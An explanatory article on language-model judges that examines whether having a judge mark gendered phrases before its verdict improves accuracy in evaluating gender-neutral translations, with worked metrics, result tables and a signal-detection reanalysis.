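# Fine-grained annotation before the verdict in language-model judges, and when it helps

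## What a language-model judge does, and what annotation adds

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to evaluate a text and return a label or score. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write this as E ← P(x ⊕ C). The model P receives the text x and a context C, which contains the instructions and often some worked examples. It then generates the evaluation E one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. E can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two texts or a pick from several options. The verdict is the final label or score for the whole text.

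Besides a verdict, a language-model judge can write an explanation of the verdict and feedback on how to improve the text, according to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024). Fine-grained annotation is narrower. It marks the particular phrases, errors or claims that the verdict depends on.

People use language-model judges because expert readers are slow, expensive and not always consistent, and automatic metrics are crude. BLEU, for example, counts the words that a text shares with a reference, so it penalises a good answer in different words. Judges now grade benchmark answers, verify facts, rank candidate texts and steer other models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning and to pick the best of several sampled answers. With 40 samples to choose from, the chosen answer scored on average 17.2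 points higher than a single sample. Some judges label text that no model wrote. Under the checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), researchers should state whether their model does this or evaluates model output. The experiments on gender-neutral translation include both tasks.

### Scoring a judge against gold labels

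Researchers assess a judge by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, the labels they take as correct. Human readers often supply these, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes agreement with human preferences as a common measure. Zhang and colleagues instead used the majority vote of three stronger models. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models check answers to hard exam questions and used near-consensus among those judges to set 553 of the 600 gold labels. Accuracy against labels that come from models measures agreement with those models, so it does not reveal an error that all of them share. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also cite a count of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

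An invented example illustrates the usual measures. Suppose 40 of 100 sentences have the gold label NEUTRAL, because nothing in them reveals a person's gender, and the other 60 have the gold label GENDERED. A judge labels 30 sentences NEUTRAL, 24 of them correctly.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the gold label | (24 + 54) / 100 = 0.78 |
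| Precision for NEUTRAL | Share of the judge's NEUTRAL verdicts that are right | 24 / 30 = 0.80 |
| Recall for NEUTRAL | Share of the truly neutral sentences that the judge labels NEUTRAL | 24 / 40 = 0.60 |
| F1 for NEUTRAL | Harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R) | 0.96 / 1.40 = 0.69 |
| Correlation with human scores | How closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | Humans 1, 2, 3, 4 and judge 2, 3, 4, 5: correlation 1 |

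Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is. In the example, a judge that labelled all hundred cases GENDERED would have an accuracy of 0.60 but a recall of zero for NEUTRAL. GENDERED would be its default label, the label a judge tends to give when it does not tell the cases apart. Discrimination is how well a judge separates the two classes, whichever label it favours. Measuring it requires the recall for each class (0.60 for NEUTRAL and 0.90 for GENDERED in the example), which some papers report as the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

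Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, gives the rarer label the same weight as the common one. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), which scored two judges on 1,000 machine translations with gold labels, the open model Qwen 2.5 72B reached an accuracy of 0.87 on Italian but a macro-F1 of 0.78. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) adds two measures to accuracy: Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two labellers would reach by chance (0.52 in the example), and Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. Correlation does not detect a constant error, so the judge in the last row of the table has a perfect correlation even though it scores every item one point too high.

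### One sentence, two prompts

Take the invented sentence "The new teachers met the head of the school, and each brought his own laptop." The judge is to write GENDERED if at least one expression gives a person's gender, and NEUTRAL otherwise. This is an any-violation rule: the whole text fails if at least one of its parts fails. A label-only prompt lets the judge write nothing but the verdict, so the complete output is this:

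```
{"label": "GENDERED"}
```

An annotate-then-judge prompt makes the judge write the annotations first and the verdict after them. Here M stands for masculine, F for feminine and N for neutral:

```
{
  "phrases": [
    {"text": "The new teachers", "gender": "N"},
    {"text": "the head of the school", "gender": "N"},
    {"text": "each", "gender": "N"},
    {"text": "his", "gender": "M"}
  ],
  "label": "GENDERED"
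}
```

Each marked stretch of text is a span. The two verdicts agree, but in the second output the label comes after a list of annotations, and a few lines of code could derive the label from that list, since a single M or F is enough to decide it. In *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025), the model writes the label itself, so the label can contradict the list.

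Structured generation ensures that a model asked for only a label returns only a label, which instructions alone do not guarantee. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the required format still permits and blocks all the others. Piergentili and colleagues used this method with all their prompts, with a JSON schema (a template of named fields) as the format. In their label-only prompts, they also instruct the judge to find the phrases about people and consider the gender of each one, but the format allows it to write only the label.

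### Why the annotation has to come first

A language model generates each token based only on the prompt and the tokens already written. Let v be the verdict and a the annotation. If the verdict comes first, the probability of the output is p(v | x, C) · p(a | x, C, v), so the verdict does not depend on the annotation. If the annotation comes first, the probability is p(a | x, C) · p(v | x, C, a), so the verdict can depend on the annotation.

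Whether a judge gives its score before or after its reasons can change the score substantially. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) asked four OpenAI models to rate the problems in sets of dialogues from 1 (none) to 10 (severe). One version of GPT-4 gave an average of 3.26 when the score came first and 5.34 when the reasons came first. A later version's average barely changed, from 7.69 to 7.54. Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, so their result does not show that either order is more accurate.

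Field order is also easy to overlook in a published comparison. The prompts in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) request a JSON object with the verdict before the score and the rationale. A judge cannot base its verdict on a list of claims that it writes afterwards. A reasoning model can still go through the text before giving its verdict, because its developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

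Annotation is a special case of chain of thought, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) define in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* as a series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer. When they put the reasoning after the answer, performance on maths word problems fell to about the level of prompts without reasoning. In an annotate-then-judge prompt, the prompt's designer, rather than the model, chooses the steps and their form.

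An annotation must come before the verdict to influence it, but coming first does not guarantee influence. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model's conclusion may in effect be fixed before it writes its reasoning. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes replacing it with an ellipsis and inserting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. For the sentence about the teachers, the equivalent would be to change the mark on "his" from M to N and see whether the label flips. Influence is also not always helpful. Zhang and colleagues found that a free-form critique written before the verdict was often worse than one written after it, possibly because a wrong critique leads to a wrong verdict.

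### Phrases, errors and claims

Annotations differ in what they pick out. In the example above, the judge marks every phrase of one kind, those that refer to a person, whether or not anything is wrong with them. Three of the four entries are harmless. Because the list is supposed to include every such phrase, a reader can notice if one is missing.

A judge that marks errors lists only faults. Translation evaluators do this under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme devised for human annotators in which each error receives a type and a severity, and the severities determine the score. Each mark therefore already contributes to the verdict. An empty list may mean that the translation is flawless or that the judge missed its errors.

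For factual answers, the unit of annotation is usually the atomic claim, a single factual statement taken from a longer answer. "The head of the school, a chemist, retired in 2019" contains two claims, that the head is a chemist and that the head retired in 2019. The judge checks each claim against a source. A claim is not always a span of the answer's text, because the judge often has to rephrase the text to isolate it. Rephrasing can drop a condition or attach a date to the wrong event. The usual alternative is a holistic rubric, a list of criteria that the judge applies to the whole answer.

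### What could explain a gain

If verdicts improve once annotations precede them, at least five things could be responsible, and they may well act together.

Annotation may help simply by giving the judge extra computation. Every token that a model writes before the verdict gives it another pass through the network, whatever the token means. Wei and colleagues tested this by having models print dots in place of reasoning, and found about the same performance as with no reasoning. Results for newer models are less clear-cut. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens between question and answer raised the accuracy of the open model Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6% on problems that call for the sum of two recalled facts, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's from 21.1% to 24.1%. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) paired shorter and longer solutions that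 the same model had written to the same plan. Across 13 reasoning models, the longer solutions were no more accurate on a set of maths problems (a difference of −0.5 percentage points), and where length did help, the extra text tended to contain checking. These studies tested question answering rather than judging. The equivalent control for a judge would replace the list of phrases with filler of equal length.

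Annotation may also make the judge search the whole text. A label-only judge can base its verdict on the first striking word, whereas a judge that has to list every person must read as far as "his own laptop". If this is why annotation helps, the gain should grow with the length of the text and the number of people in it. Under an any-violation rule, the gain should also come mainly from texts that the label-only judge wrongly passed and the annotating judge correctly fails.

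Marking phrases as M, F or N also spells out what GENDERED means, including in awkward cases such as nouns that have a grammatical gender but refer to people of any gender. If this is why annotation helps, a label-only prompt with an equally explicit definition should do just as well. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) offers indirect support from free-form reasoning, which raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.422 to 0.487 when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer, but only from 0.664 to 0.666 when it had both.

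Annotation may also just change the judge's default label. If a label-only judge writes GENDERED too often, any prompt that makes it write NEUTRAL more often can raise accuracy, even if the judge is no better at telling the two apart. Prompts can shift defaults. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff replaced their shortest prompt with their longest, the share of the judges' errors that came from accepting a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy barely changed. In the invented set of 100 sentences, a judge that gets eight more neutral sentences right and eight more gendered ones wrong still scores 0.78, so the change shows up only in the recall for each class.

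The last candidate explanation is in the prompt rather than the output. Both kinds of prompt often contain worked examples, but an annotate-then-judge prompt also marks the phrases in them. Eight examples with four marked phrases each supply 32 small decisions, while a label-only prompt supplies eight labels. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses the same examples in both conditions but removes the reasoning in one, so the two conditions have the same questions but different amounts of information. A stricter control would show the marked examples to both judges and have one of them write only the label.

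## Judging gender-neutral translation with and without phrase marks

The most direct comparison of label-only and annotate-then-judge prompts comes from gender-neutral translation. In a study released in April 2025, Piergentili and colleagues gave five models the same translations under both kinds of prompt and concluded that all five are consistently more accurate when they mark phrases first. Their results support this conclusion for human translations but only partly for machine translations, and they did not test several possible causes of the gain.

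### The task

English often leaves a person's gender unspecified where Spanish, Italian or German grammar requires a choice. For example, "Working as a teacher makes me happy" can be translated into Spanish as "Trabajar como profesor me hace contento" if the speaker is a man, or "Trabajar como profesora me hace contenta" if the speaker is a woman. A gender-neutral translation avoids the choice when the source gives no reason to make it. "Trabajar como docente me hace feliz" does this with a noun and an adjective that have the same form for any gender. A translator can also rephrase, as in "Trabajar como persona que enseña me procura mucha alegría", roughly "working as someone who teaches gives me a lot of joy".

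Gender-neutral translations are hard to evaluate automatically because one small word can make them gendered, while a complete rewording may leave them neutral. Adding "una" to the neutral Spanish phrase "como docente" ("as a teacher") makes it refer to a woman. Two good neutral translations may also have little in common. For *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, three professional translators per language neutralised the same 200 sentences. Their solutions were identical in only 9.3% of cases in German, 11% in Spanish and 14.9% in Greek. A metric that counts the words shared with a reference translation is therefore a poor guide to neutrality.

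### Four prompts

Two of the four prompts in the study include only the translation, and the other two also include the English source. In each pair, the judge gives only a label with one prompt, and annotates before giving the label with the other.

A judge that sees only the translation chooses between GENDERED and NEUTRAL under the any-violation rule. Its verdict does not settle whether the translation is good, since gender is sometimes warranted, as when "Madam President" is translated as "Señora Presidenta". A judge that also sees the source therefore chooses among three labels. CORRECTLY GENDERED means the gender in the translation matches the source, and WRONGLY GENDERED means it contradicts the source or has no basis there. NEUTRAL covers every translation without gendered expressions and never counts as a mistake, even if the source states the gender. Piergentili and colleagues acknowledge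 that this is too lenient for a sentence about, say, men's risk of heart attacks, but such sentences make up less than 3% of their test data.

In the annotate-then-judge versions, the judge first marks each phrase about people as masculine (M), feminine (F) or neutral (N). If it is given the English source, it also marks each phrase as correct or wrong. A masculine or feminine phrase is correct only if the source contains a matching cue, such as "he" or "Ms", and names do not count as cues. Neutral phrases are always correct.

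One of the study's examples is a sentence about economic policy, which should proceed openly so that "the citizens do not feel that they are being swindled or sacrificed". The Spanish translation has "los ciudadanos no se sientan estafados o víctimas sacrificadas". With the source in view, GPT-4o wrote these annotations, followed by the label WRONGLY GENDERED:

| Phrase | Gender | Compared with the source |
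|---|---|---|
| los ciudadanos (the citizens) | M | wrong |
| se sientan estafados (feel swindled) | M | wrong |
| víctimas sacrificadas (sacrificed victims) | N | correct |

"Los ciudadanos" is a masculine plural, and "estafados" takes a masculine ending to agree with it. Nothing in the English indicates that the citizens are men, so both phrases are wrong. The third phrase is harder to mark because "víctimas" and "sacrificadas" are grammatically feminine, but a "víctima" can be a person of any gender. The judge's instructions are to consider only social gender, the gender that a phrase conveys about a person, so N is the right mark.

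GPT-4o also gave the right label for this sentence under both label-only prompts, so the example illustrates the format but doesn't show a gain in accuracy. An editor can still use the list to find the problem. Replacing "los ciudadanos" with "la ciudadanía" (the citizenry), as a translator did in another test sentence, would remove the first masculine form, but the participle would then need attention too.

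### Test sentences and models

The test sentences come from mGeNTE, a collection built from the proceedings of the European Parliament. For each target language it contains 1,500 English sentences. Half of them include words that reveal a person's gender, such as "Madam" or "her", and half do not. Every sentence has two professional translations, one gendered and one neutral. That gives about 3,000 texts to judge in each of Italian, Spanish and German. (A Greek part followed later.)

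The gold labels follow from this structure. With two labels, half of the texts are GENDERED and half are NEUTRAL. With three, a gendered translation is CORRECTLY GENDERED if the English sentence contains gender cues and WRONGLY GENDERED if it does not, so each of these labels applies to a quarter of the texts and NEUTRAL applies to the other half. A judge that always answered NEUTRAL would have an accuracy of 50% in both cases, and one that always answered GENDERED would have 50% with two labels.

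mGeNTE also edits sentences that mention several people so that each sentence requires a single gender throughout. This keeps the gold labels clear but leaves out a common difficulty. If a translation got one person's gender right and another's wrong, two of the three labels in the prompt would fit it.

The judges were the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and four open models: Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion and with 72 billion parameters, Mistral Small 3, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. All five have since been superseded. Piergentili and colleagues checked that the models could translate into the three languages. Most did about as well as or better than Tower 13B, a specialised translation model, while the DeepSeek distillation scored slightly lower in each language. Poor knowledge of Spanish or German therefore probably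 does not explain the very low scores some judges received.

Every prompt included eight worked examples, balanced between gendered and neutral translations and between sources with and without gender cues. The researchers removed the example sentences from the test data.

### Accuracy on human translations

Marking phrases before judging raised accuracy for every model in every language, whether or not the judge saw the source. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the label-only prompt before each arrow and the annotate-then-judge prompt after it. The "two labels" column merges CORRECTLY GENDERED and WRONGLY GENDERED into GENDERED, so it can be compared with the column before it.

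| Language | Judge | Translation only | With source, two labels | With source, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | GPT-4o | 75.24 → 84.25 | 52.61 → 90.72 | 32.64 → 77.38 |
| Italian | Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.91 → 75.57 | 50.17 → 80.46 | 29.49 → 75.24 |
| Italian | Qwen 2.5 32B | 62.77 → 70.11 | 50.71 → 71.95 | 29.86 → 66.55 |
| Italian | DeepSeek distillation | 56.40 → 65.65 | 51.38 → 66.09 | 28.22 → 60.59 |
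| German | GPT-4o | 87.80 → 90.72 | 81.03 → 91.76 | 71.25 → 84.22 |
| German | Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.64 → 82.68 | 60.19 → 87.50 | 48.42 → 82.48 |
| German | Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.42 → 74.77 | 64.71 → 78.86 | 52.38 → 73.93 |
| German | DeepSeek distillation | 51.68 → 74.48 | 59.0 → 70.76 | 37.00 → 65.13 |
| Spanish | GPT-4o | 79.43 → 89.08 | 75.14 → 95.08 | 67.16 → 80.73 |
| Spanish | Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.91 → 79.39 | 56.54 → 82.98 | 46.88 → 77.68 |
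| Spanish | Qwen 2.5 32B | 63.84 → 70.59 | 72.95 → 78.91 | 61.43 → 73.26 |
| Spanish | DeepSeek distillation | 54.46 → 71.65 | 56.97 → 74.30 | 37.13 → 68.84 |

Mistral Small is missing from the table because some of its published figures contain copying errors. For example, its overall two-label accuracies for German are identical to those for Spanish and do not match the German results they are supposed to average. Mistral Small is also more accurate with phrase marks in every published comparison.

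The gains are too large and too consistent to be due to chance. With 3,000 texts and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. The smallest gain in the table is 2.9 points, for GPT-4o on German translations without the source.

Phrase marks helped a judge much more if it did badly without them. When Qwen 2.5 72B saw only the translation and wrote only a label, its accuracy was just over 50% in all three languages, about what it would have scored by always giving the same answer. With phrase marks it reached between 75% and 83%, ahead of the smaller Qwen model, which had beaten it in every language under the label-only prompt. The larger model could evidently do the task, but did not show it with the label-only prompt. Piergentili and colleagues attribute most of the gains to neutral translations that the label-only judges had called GENDERED. This leaves open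 whether the marks helped the judges tell neutral translations from gendered ones or corrected a default label.

With label-only prompts, GPT-4o's two-label accuracy was lower in all three languages when it saw the English source, but with phrase marks it was higher in all three. When marking phrases, the judge that saw the source also labeled each one as correct or wrong. The study does not separate the benefit of seeing the source from the benefit of this second mark.

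Choosing among three labels is harder because the judge also has to match each gendered phrase with a cue in the English. With label-only prompts, most of the judges in the table scored below the 50% they would get by always answering NEUTRAL. With phrase marks, all of them scored above 60%, and GPT-4o reached 84.22% on German. This version of the task is also the most useful in practice, because if a judge sees only the translation and labels it gendered, someone else must still check whether the source justified it.

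### Comparison with a trained classifier

Before this study, researchers had used a small classifier to recognise neutral Italian. The doctoral thesis *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, 2026) describes its training. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences in masculine, feminine and neutral versions, and researchers fine-tuned an Italian language model with 0.11 billion parameters on about 240,000 of them. In an earlier test on the output of two commercial translation systems, the classifier distinguished gendered from neutral translations with 87% to 90% accuracy. The best conventional metric, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into a reference translation, reached about 78%.

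On the Italian mGeNTE translations, the classifier's accuracy was 81.37%. GPT-4o did worse with a label-only prompt, at 75.24% without the source and 52.61% with it. It beat the classifier only with phrase marks. No open model beat the classifier under any prompt, although the open models are hundreds of times larger. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest, at 80.46%.

The classifier has drawbacks that this comparison does not reflect. It does not use the source text, and it works only for Italian. A new language would require new training data, whereas the prompts needed little more than new example phrases for each language.

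### Results on machine translations

Professional translations make a clean test, but a judge will mostly evaluate machine translations. Piergentili and colleagues therefore ran the same prompts on 1,080 Italian translations that GPT-4 had produced when earlier researchers asked it to translate neutrally. None of the source sentences contained a gender cue. Human experts had labelled 740 of the translations neutral and the other 340 partly or fully gendered. The study treats all 340 as GENDERED.

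Because the classes are uneven, the study reports precision, recall and F1 for NEUTRAL instead of accuracy. The table gives F1 in per cent.

| Judge | Translation only, label-only | Translation only, phrases first | With source, label-only | With source, phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.74 | 87.02 | 12.82 | 86.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 14.00 | 82.84 | 78.49 | 82.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 61.17 | 67.21 | 76.87 | 77.29 |
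| Mistral Small | 63.43 | 74.43 | 79.72 | 75.28 |
| DeepSeek distillation | 41.78 | 60.44 | 66.86 | 58.03 |

Phrase marks helped all five judges when they were given only the translation. When the source was included too, the marks helped GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B, made almost no difference to Qwen 2.5 32B, and lowered the scores of Mistral Small and the DeepSeek distillation. The paper describes a consistent improvement for all the judges in its abstract, but acknowledges in its discussion that the trend is not coherent for the weaker models.

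These F1 scores are hard to interpret because a judge that called every translation NEUTRAL would score 81.3%, with a precision of 740/1,080 (0.685) and a recall of 1. Of the language-model judges, only GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B exceed that, Qwen by less than two points. The classifier, at 86.09%, is less than a point behind GPT-4o's best result.

For the same reason, the two falls do not show that the marks made those judges worse at telling the classes apart. The number of correct verdicts in each class can be calculated from the published precision and recall. With the label-only prompt and the source in view, the DeepSeek distillation recognised 464 of the 740 neutral translations and 156 of the 340 gendered ones. With phrase marks it recognised 356 and 209. It became stricter about calling a translation neutral, losing about 15 percentage points on the neutral class and gaining about 16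 on the gendered class, and F1 for NEUTRAL mostly reflects the loss. Mistral Small also became stricter, with its precision rising from 75.70% to 78.85% and its recall falling from 84.19% to 72.03%.

GPT-4o also became stricter with phrase marks when it saw only the translation, and its overall accuracy rose from about 72% to 81%. Under the label-only prompt it wrongly passed 269 of the 340 gendered translations as NEUTRAL, compared with 161 with phrase marks. It also wrongly failed more neutral translations, 46 instead of 28. This would be expected if writing out the phrases made the judge search the whole sentence, because GPT-4's translations were meant to be neutral and the partly neutral ones may contain only a gendered word or two. Qwen 2.5 72B instead became more lenient. It labelled just 60 of the 1,080 translations NEUTRAL under the label-only prompt and 839 with phrase marks.

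GPT-4o's F1 with the source and the label-only Italian prompt is only 12.82% because it labelled just 55 of the 740 neutral translations NEUTRAL, about 7%. Yet it gave that label to 63 of the 340 gendered ones, about 19%. A judge that guessed would not usually favour the wrong class this clearly. The same prompt also left every model at about 50% on the human translations, while the German and Spanish versions gave GPT-4o 81% and 75%. Oddly, the open models did reasonably well with the Italian prompt on the machine translations. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and a fault in the prompt or its examples is one possibility. GPT-4o's rise from 52.61% to 90.72% in Italian is therefore weak evidence for the size of the effect. Its gains with the source in German (10.7 points) and Spanish (19.9 points) are safer to rely on.

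### How well the design isolates the phrase marks

The label-only prompts in this study are detailed. Like the annotate-then-judge prompts, they include instructions to find the phrases about people and consider their gender, along with example phrases for each gender, such as the Italian "i cittadini" (masculine) and "la cittadinanza" (neutral). When given the source text, the label-only judge must also assess the correctness of "each extracted phrase", although the output format has no place for extracted phrases.

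The main difference is therefore that only one judge writes out the phrases. This makes the comparison fairer than it would be with a one-line label-only prompt. Both judges also read nearly the same definition of GENDERED, so annotation is less likely to help by spelling out what the label means. Extra computation and a more thorough search remain possible explanations, but the study has no filler-text condition to tell them apart.

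The prompts may also differ in how they present the worked examples. Piergentili and colleagues state that they used the same eight examples for each prompt, but not whether only the annotate-then-judge prompts showed them with marked phrases. The later mGeNTE study, which reused the phrase-marking prompt, describes its eight examples as annotated, which fits that possibility. If the presentation did differ, part of the gain could come from the marks the judge read rather than those it wrote. Nobody has reported a control in which the label-only judge also sees the marked examples.

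No judge in the study could reason in its own words before answering, so the results cannot show whether phrase marks are better than an ordinary chain of thought. The JSON schema may have especially hurt the DeepSeek distillation, which DeepSeek had trained to write a chain of thought first. The schema would have blocked that chain of thought if it applied from the first token, but the paper does not report whether it did. The distillation had the lowest accuracy of the four models in the table in five of the six annotate-then-judge comparisons with two labels, but this is weak evidence about reasoning models that are free to reason.

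The study scored only the final label, not the phrase marks, because mGeNTE had no gold labels for phrases at the time. A judge could have missed one phrase, marked another wrongly and still reached the right verdict. The paper also does not report how often the label contradicted the marked phrases, and a model does not always act on what it has just written. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, five translation models had to write whether a sentence called for a gendered or a neutral translation before translating it. They often produced a gendered translation even after writing NEUTRAL.

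The published version of mGeNTE now marks every gendered word in the gendered translations, between 3,736 and 4,363 words per language. Pairs of annotators agreed closely (a Dice coefficient of 0.92 or more, where 1 is perfect agreement). These marks could show which gendered words a judge overlooks, but not whether it lists all the neutral phrases or how errors in its list combine to produce a wrong verdict.

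Finally, the verdict covers only part of what makes a neutral translation good. It does not distinguish a translation with one gendered word from one with five, though the list of phrases would allow this. It also does not cover whether the neutral wording is acceptable. In Piergentili's example, a model translated "actors", in the sense of key players, into Italian as "persone" (people). This is neutral but loses the meaning, and none of the four prompts would penalise it.

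### Later use and newer models

The mGeNTE study soon used this method to judge thousands of translations into four languages, testing whether open models can translate neutrally when the source calls for it. It took the prompt that shows the source and asks for phrase marks first, added a Greek version and reduced the final label to GENDERED or NEUTRAL. In validation on 1,000 translations labelled by native speakers, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.92 and a macro-F1 of 0.87. Its accuracy was highest for Spanish (0.96) and lowest for German and Greek (0.89 each). Qwen 2.5 72B had an overall accuracy of 0.85.

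This is better than GPT-4o's earlier performance on machine translations. With the source and phrase marks, its F1 of 86.90% on the 1,080 Italian translations corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 92% for Italian in the new test. The difference may arise because half of the new sample came from English sentences that state a person's gender, and models nearly always translate those with plainly gendered forms, which are easy to recognise. The description of the sample is inconsistent, since 50 sentences of each type from each of five models would make 500 per language, not the stated 250. The validation shows that the method works well, but it did not include a label-only prompt, so it does not show how much the phrase marks contribute. For one analysis that required reliable labels, the paper used hand labels from language experts instead of the judge.

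In *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) moved from translation to rewriting, where a model has to remove unnecessary gender from an Italian text and keep its meaning. According to Piergentili's thesis, a language-model judge again scored the neutrality of the rewrites.

The closest thing to a test on a newer model is also in the thesis, where Piergentili gave the phrase-marking prompt to several models, including Qwen3 32B, a successor to one of the original judges. The test set had 750 gendered Italian sentences, 750 neutral ones and 400 that mention no people. Qwen3 32B was the most accurate of the language models, at 0.801 with the English prompt and 0.813 with an Italian translation of it, but the small classifier scored 0.856. Adding a third label for sentences without people raised Qwen3 32B to 0.830 on the original two-way question, still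 below the classifier.

These figures include sentences without people, which are easier, so they are not directly comparable with the 2025 figures. On the 1,500 sentences that mention people, Qwen3 32B had an accuracy of 0.789 with the Italian prompt. These sentences appear to be the mGeNTE translations whose English source has no gender cue, since the classifier's scores on the two sets are nearly identical. Qwen 2.5 32B had an accuracy of 0.739 on those translations with the English prompt, so the newer model seems to be about five points better. The thesis reports no label-only result for Qwen3 32B, so it is unknown whether the model still needs the phrase marks.

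No one appears to have published a head-to-head repeat of the 2025 experiment with 2026 models, and other recent work on gendered language does not fill the gap. The judge in *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering in long texts, gives the gender first, then the gendered terms and its reasoning, so the list of terms cannot inform the verdict. It identified 67% of the neutral texts, with a precision of 0.89, but there is no version with the order reversed to compare it with.

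## Better discrimination or a different default answer

A judge's accuracy can rise because it tells the two classes apart better or because it stops favouring one label. Either change could explain why phrase marks raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy on the Italian human translations from about 51% to 76%. If the judge's only problem was the wrong default label, there are fixes that take less compute than making it annotate every text.

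### Separating discrimination from the default label

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates the two changes. In this theory, each text gives the judge some amount of evidence, here of gender, and the judge answers GENDERED when that amount exceeds a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of gendered texts that the judge labels GENDERED, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of neutral texts that it labels GENDERED.

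The function z converts a share into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Two formulas then describe the judge:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

d′ measures discrimination. It is the distance between the average evidence in gendered texts and in neutral ones, in standard deviations, and it is 0 for a judge that cannot tell them apart. c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means that the judge leans towards GENDERED, and a positive c means that it leans towards NEUTRAL.

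Suppose a judge has H = 0.84 and F = 0.16. Its d′ is 2, its c is 0, and its accuracy on a balanced test set is 84%. If its threshold drops by one standard deviation, H becomes 0.98 and F becomes 0.50. Its d′ is still 2, but c is now −1 and accuracy is 74%. A prompt that moved the threshold back would raise accuracy by ten points without improving discrimination.

Both formulas assume that the evidence in each class follows a normal curve and that the two curves have the same variance. A single pair of H and F is not enough to test whether the variances are equal. The formulas also fail if a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, avoid this by adding half a case to each count and one case to each total.

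Their results make a shifted default a serious alternative explanation. They gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity, and recorded which requests the models refused. As the prompts became clearer, average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, meaning the models refused more readily, while discrimination (d′) stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports a similar pattern for credibility judgements, where most prompt changes moved c more than discrimination.

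Worked examples can have the same effect. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to compare answers about videos with reference answers. When three of its four examples were labelled Yes, the judge accepted 86% of a sample of 200 answers. It accepted 55% to 58% with the other sets of examples, and human readers accepted 56.5%. The published error counts give a d′ of 0.84 for the skewed set and between 0.43 and 0.93 for the others, so the skewed set made the judge more lenient without improving its discrimination. Piergentili and colleagues balanced their examples between gendered and neutral translations, so this cause is unlikely in their study.

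### Human translations

Piergentili and colleagues do not report d′ or c, but they publish separate accuracies for gendered translations (H) and neutral translations (1 − F). The table gives these accuracies in per cent for Italian judged without the source. The figure before each arrow is for the label-only prompt, and the figure after it is for the annotate-then-judge prompt. The last two columns are new calculations from those figures.

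| Judge | Gendered texts labelled correctly | Neutral texts labelled correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.36 → 94.30 | 71.12 → 74.20 | 1.38 → 2.23 | −0.13 → −0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98.33 → 91.02 | 3.49 → 60.12 | 0.31 → 1.60 | −1.97 → −0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 90.89 → 95.38 | 34.65 → 44.84 | 0.94 → 1.55 | −0.86 → −0.91 |
| Mistral Small | 88.00 → 94.91 | 25.80 → 38.88 | 0.53 → 1.35 | −0.91 → −0.96 |
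| DeepSeek distillation | 92.96 → 95.51 | 19.84 → 35.79 | 0.63 → 1.33 | −1.16 → −1.03 |

One entry differs from the published table, which gives 88.00 for the DeepSeek distillation on gendered texts with the label-only prompt. That figure is the same as Mistral Small's and is inconsistent with the distillation's overall accuracy, which implies 92.96.

With phrase marks, Qwen 2.5 72B lost most of its lean towards GENDERED and also became much better at telling the classes apart. With the label-only prompt, it labelled only about 77 of nearly 3,000 texts NEUTRAL, 52 of them correctly. H was 0.9833 and F was 1 − 0.0349 = 0.9651, so z(H) was 2.13 and z(F) was 1.81. With phrase marks, z(H) fell to 1.34 and z(F) fell to −0.26.

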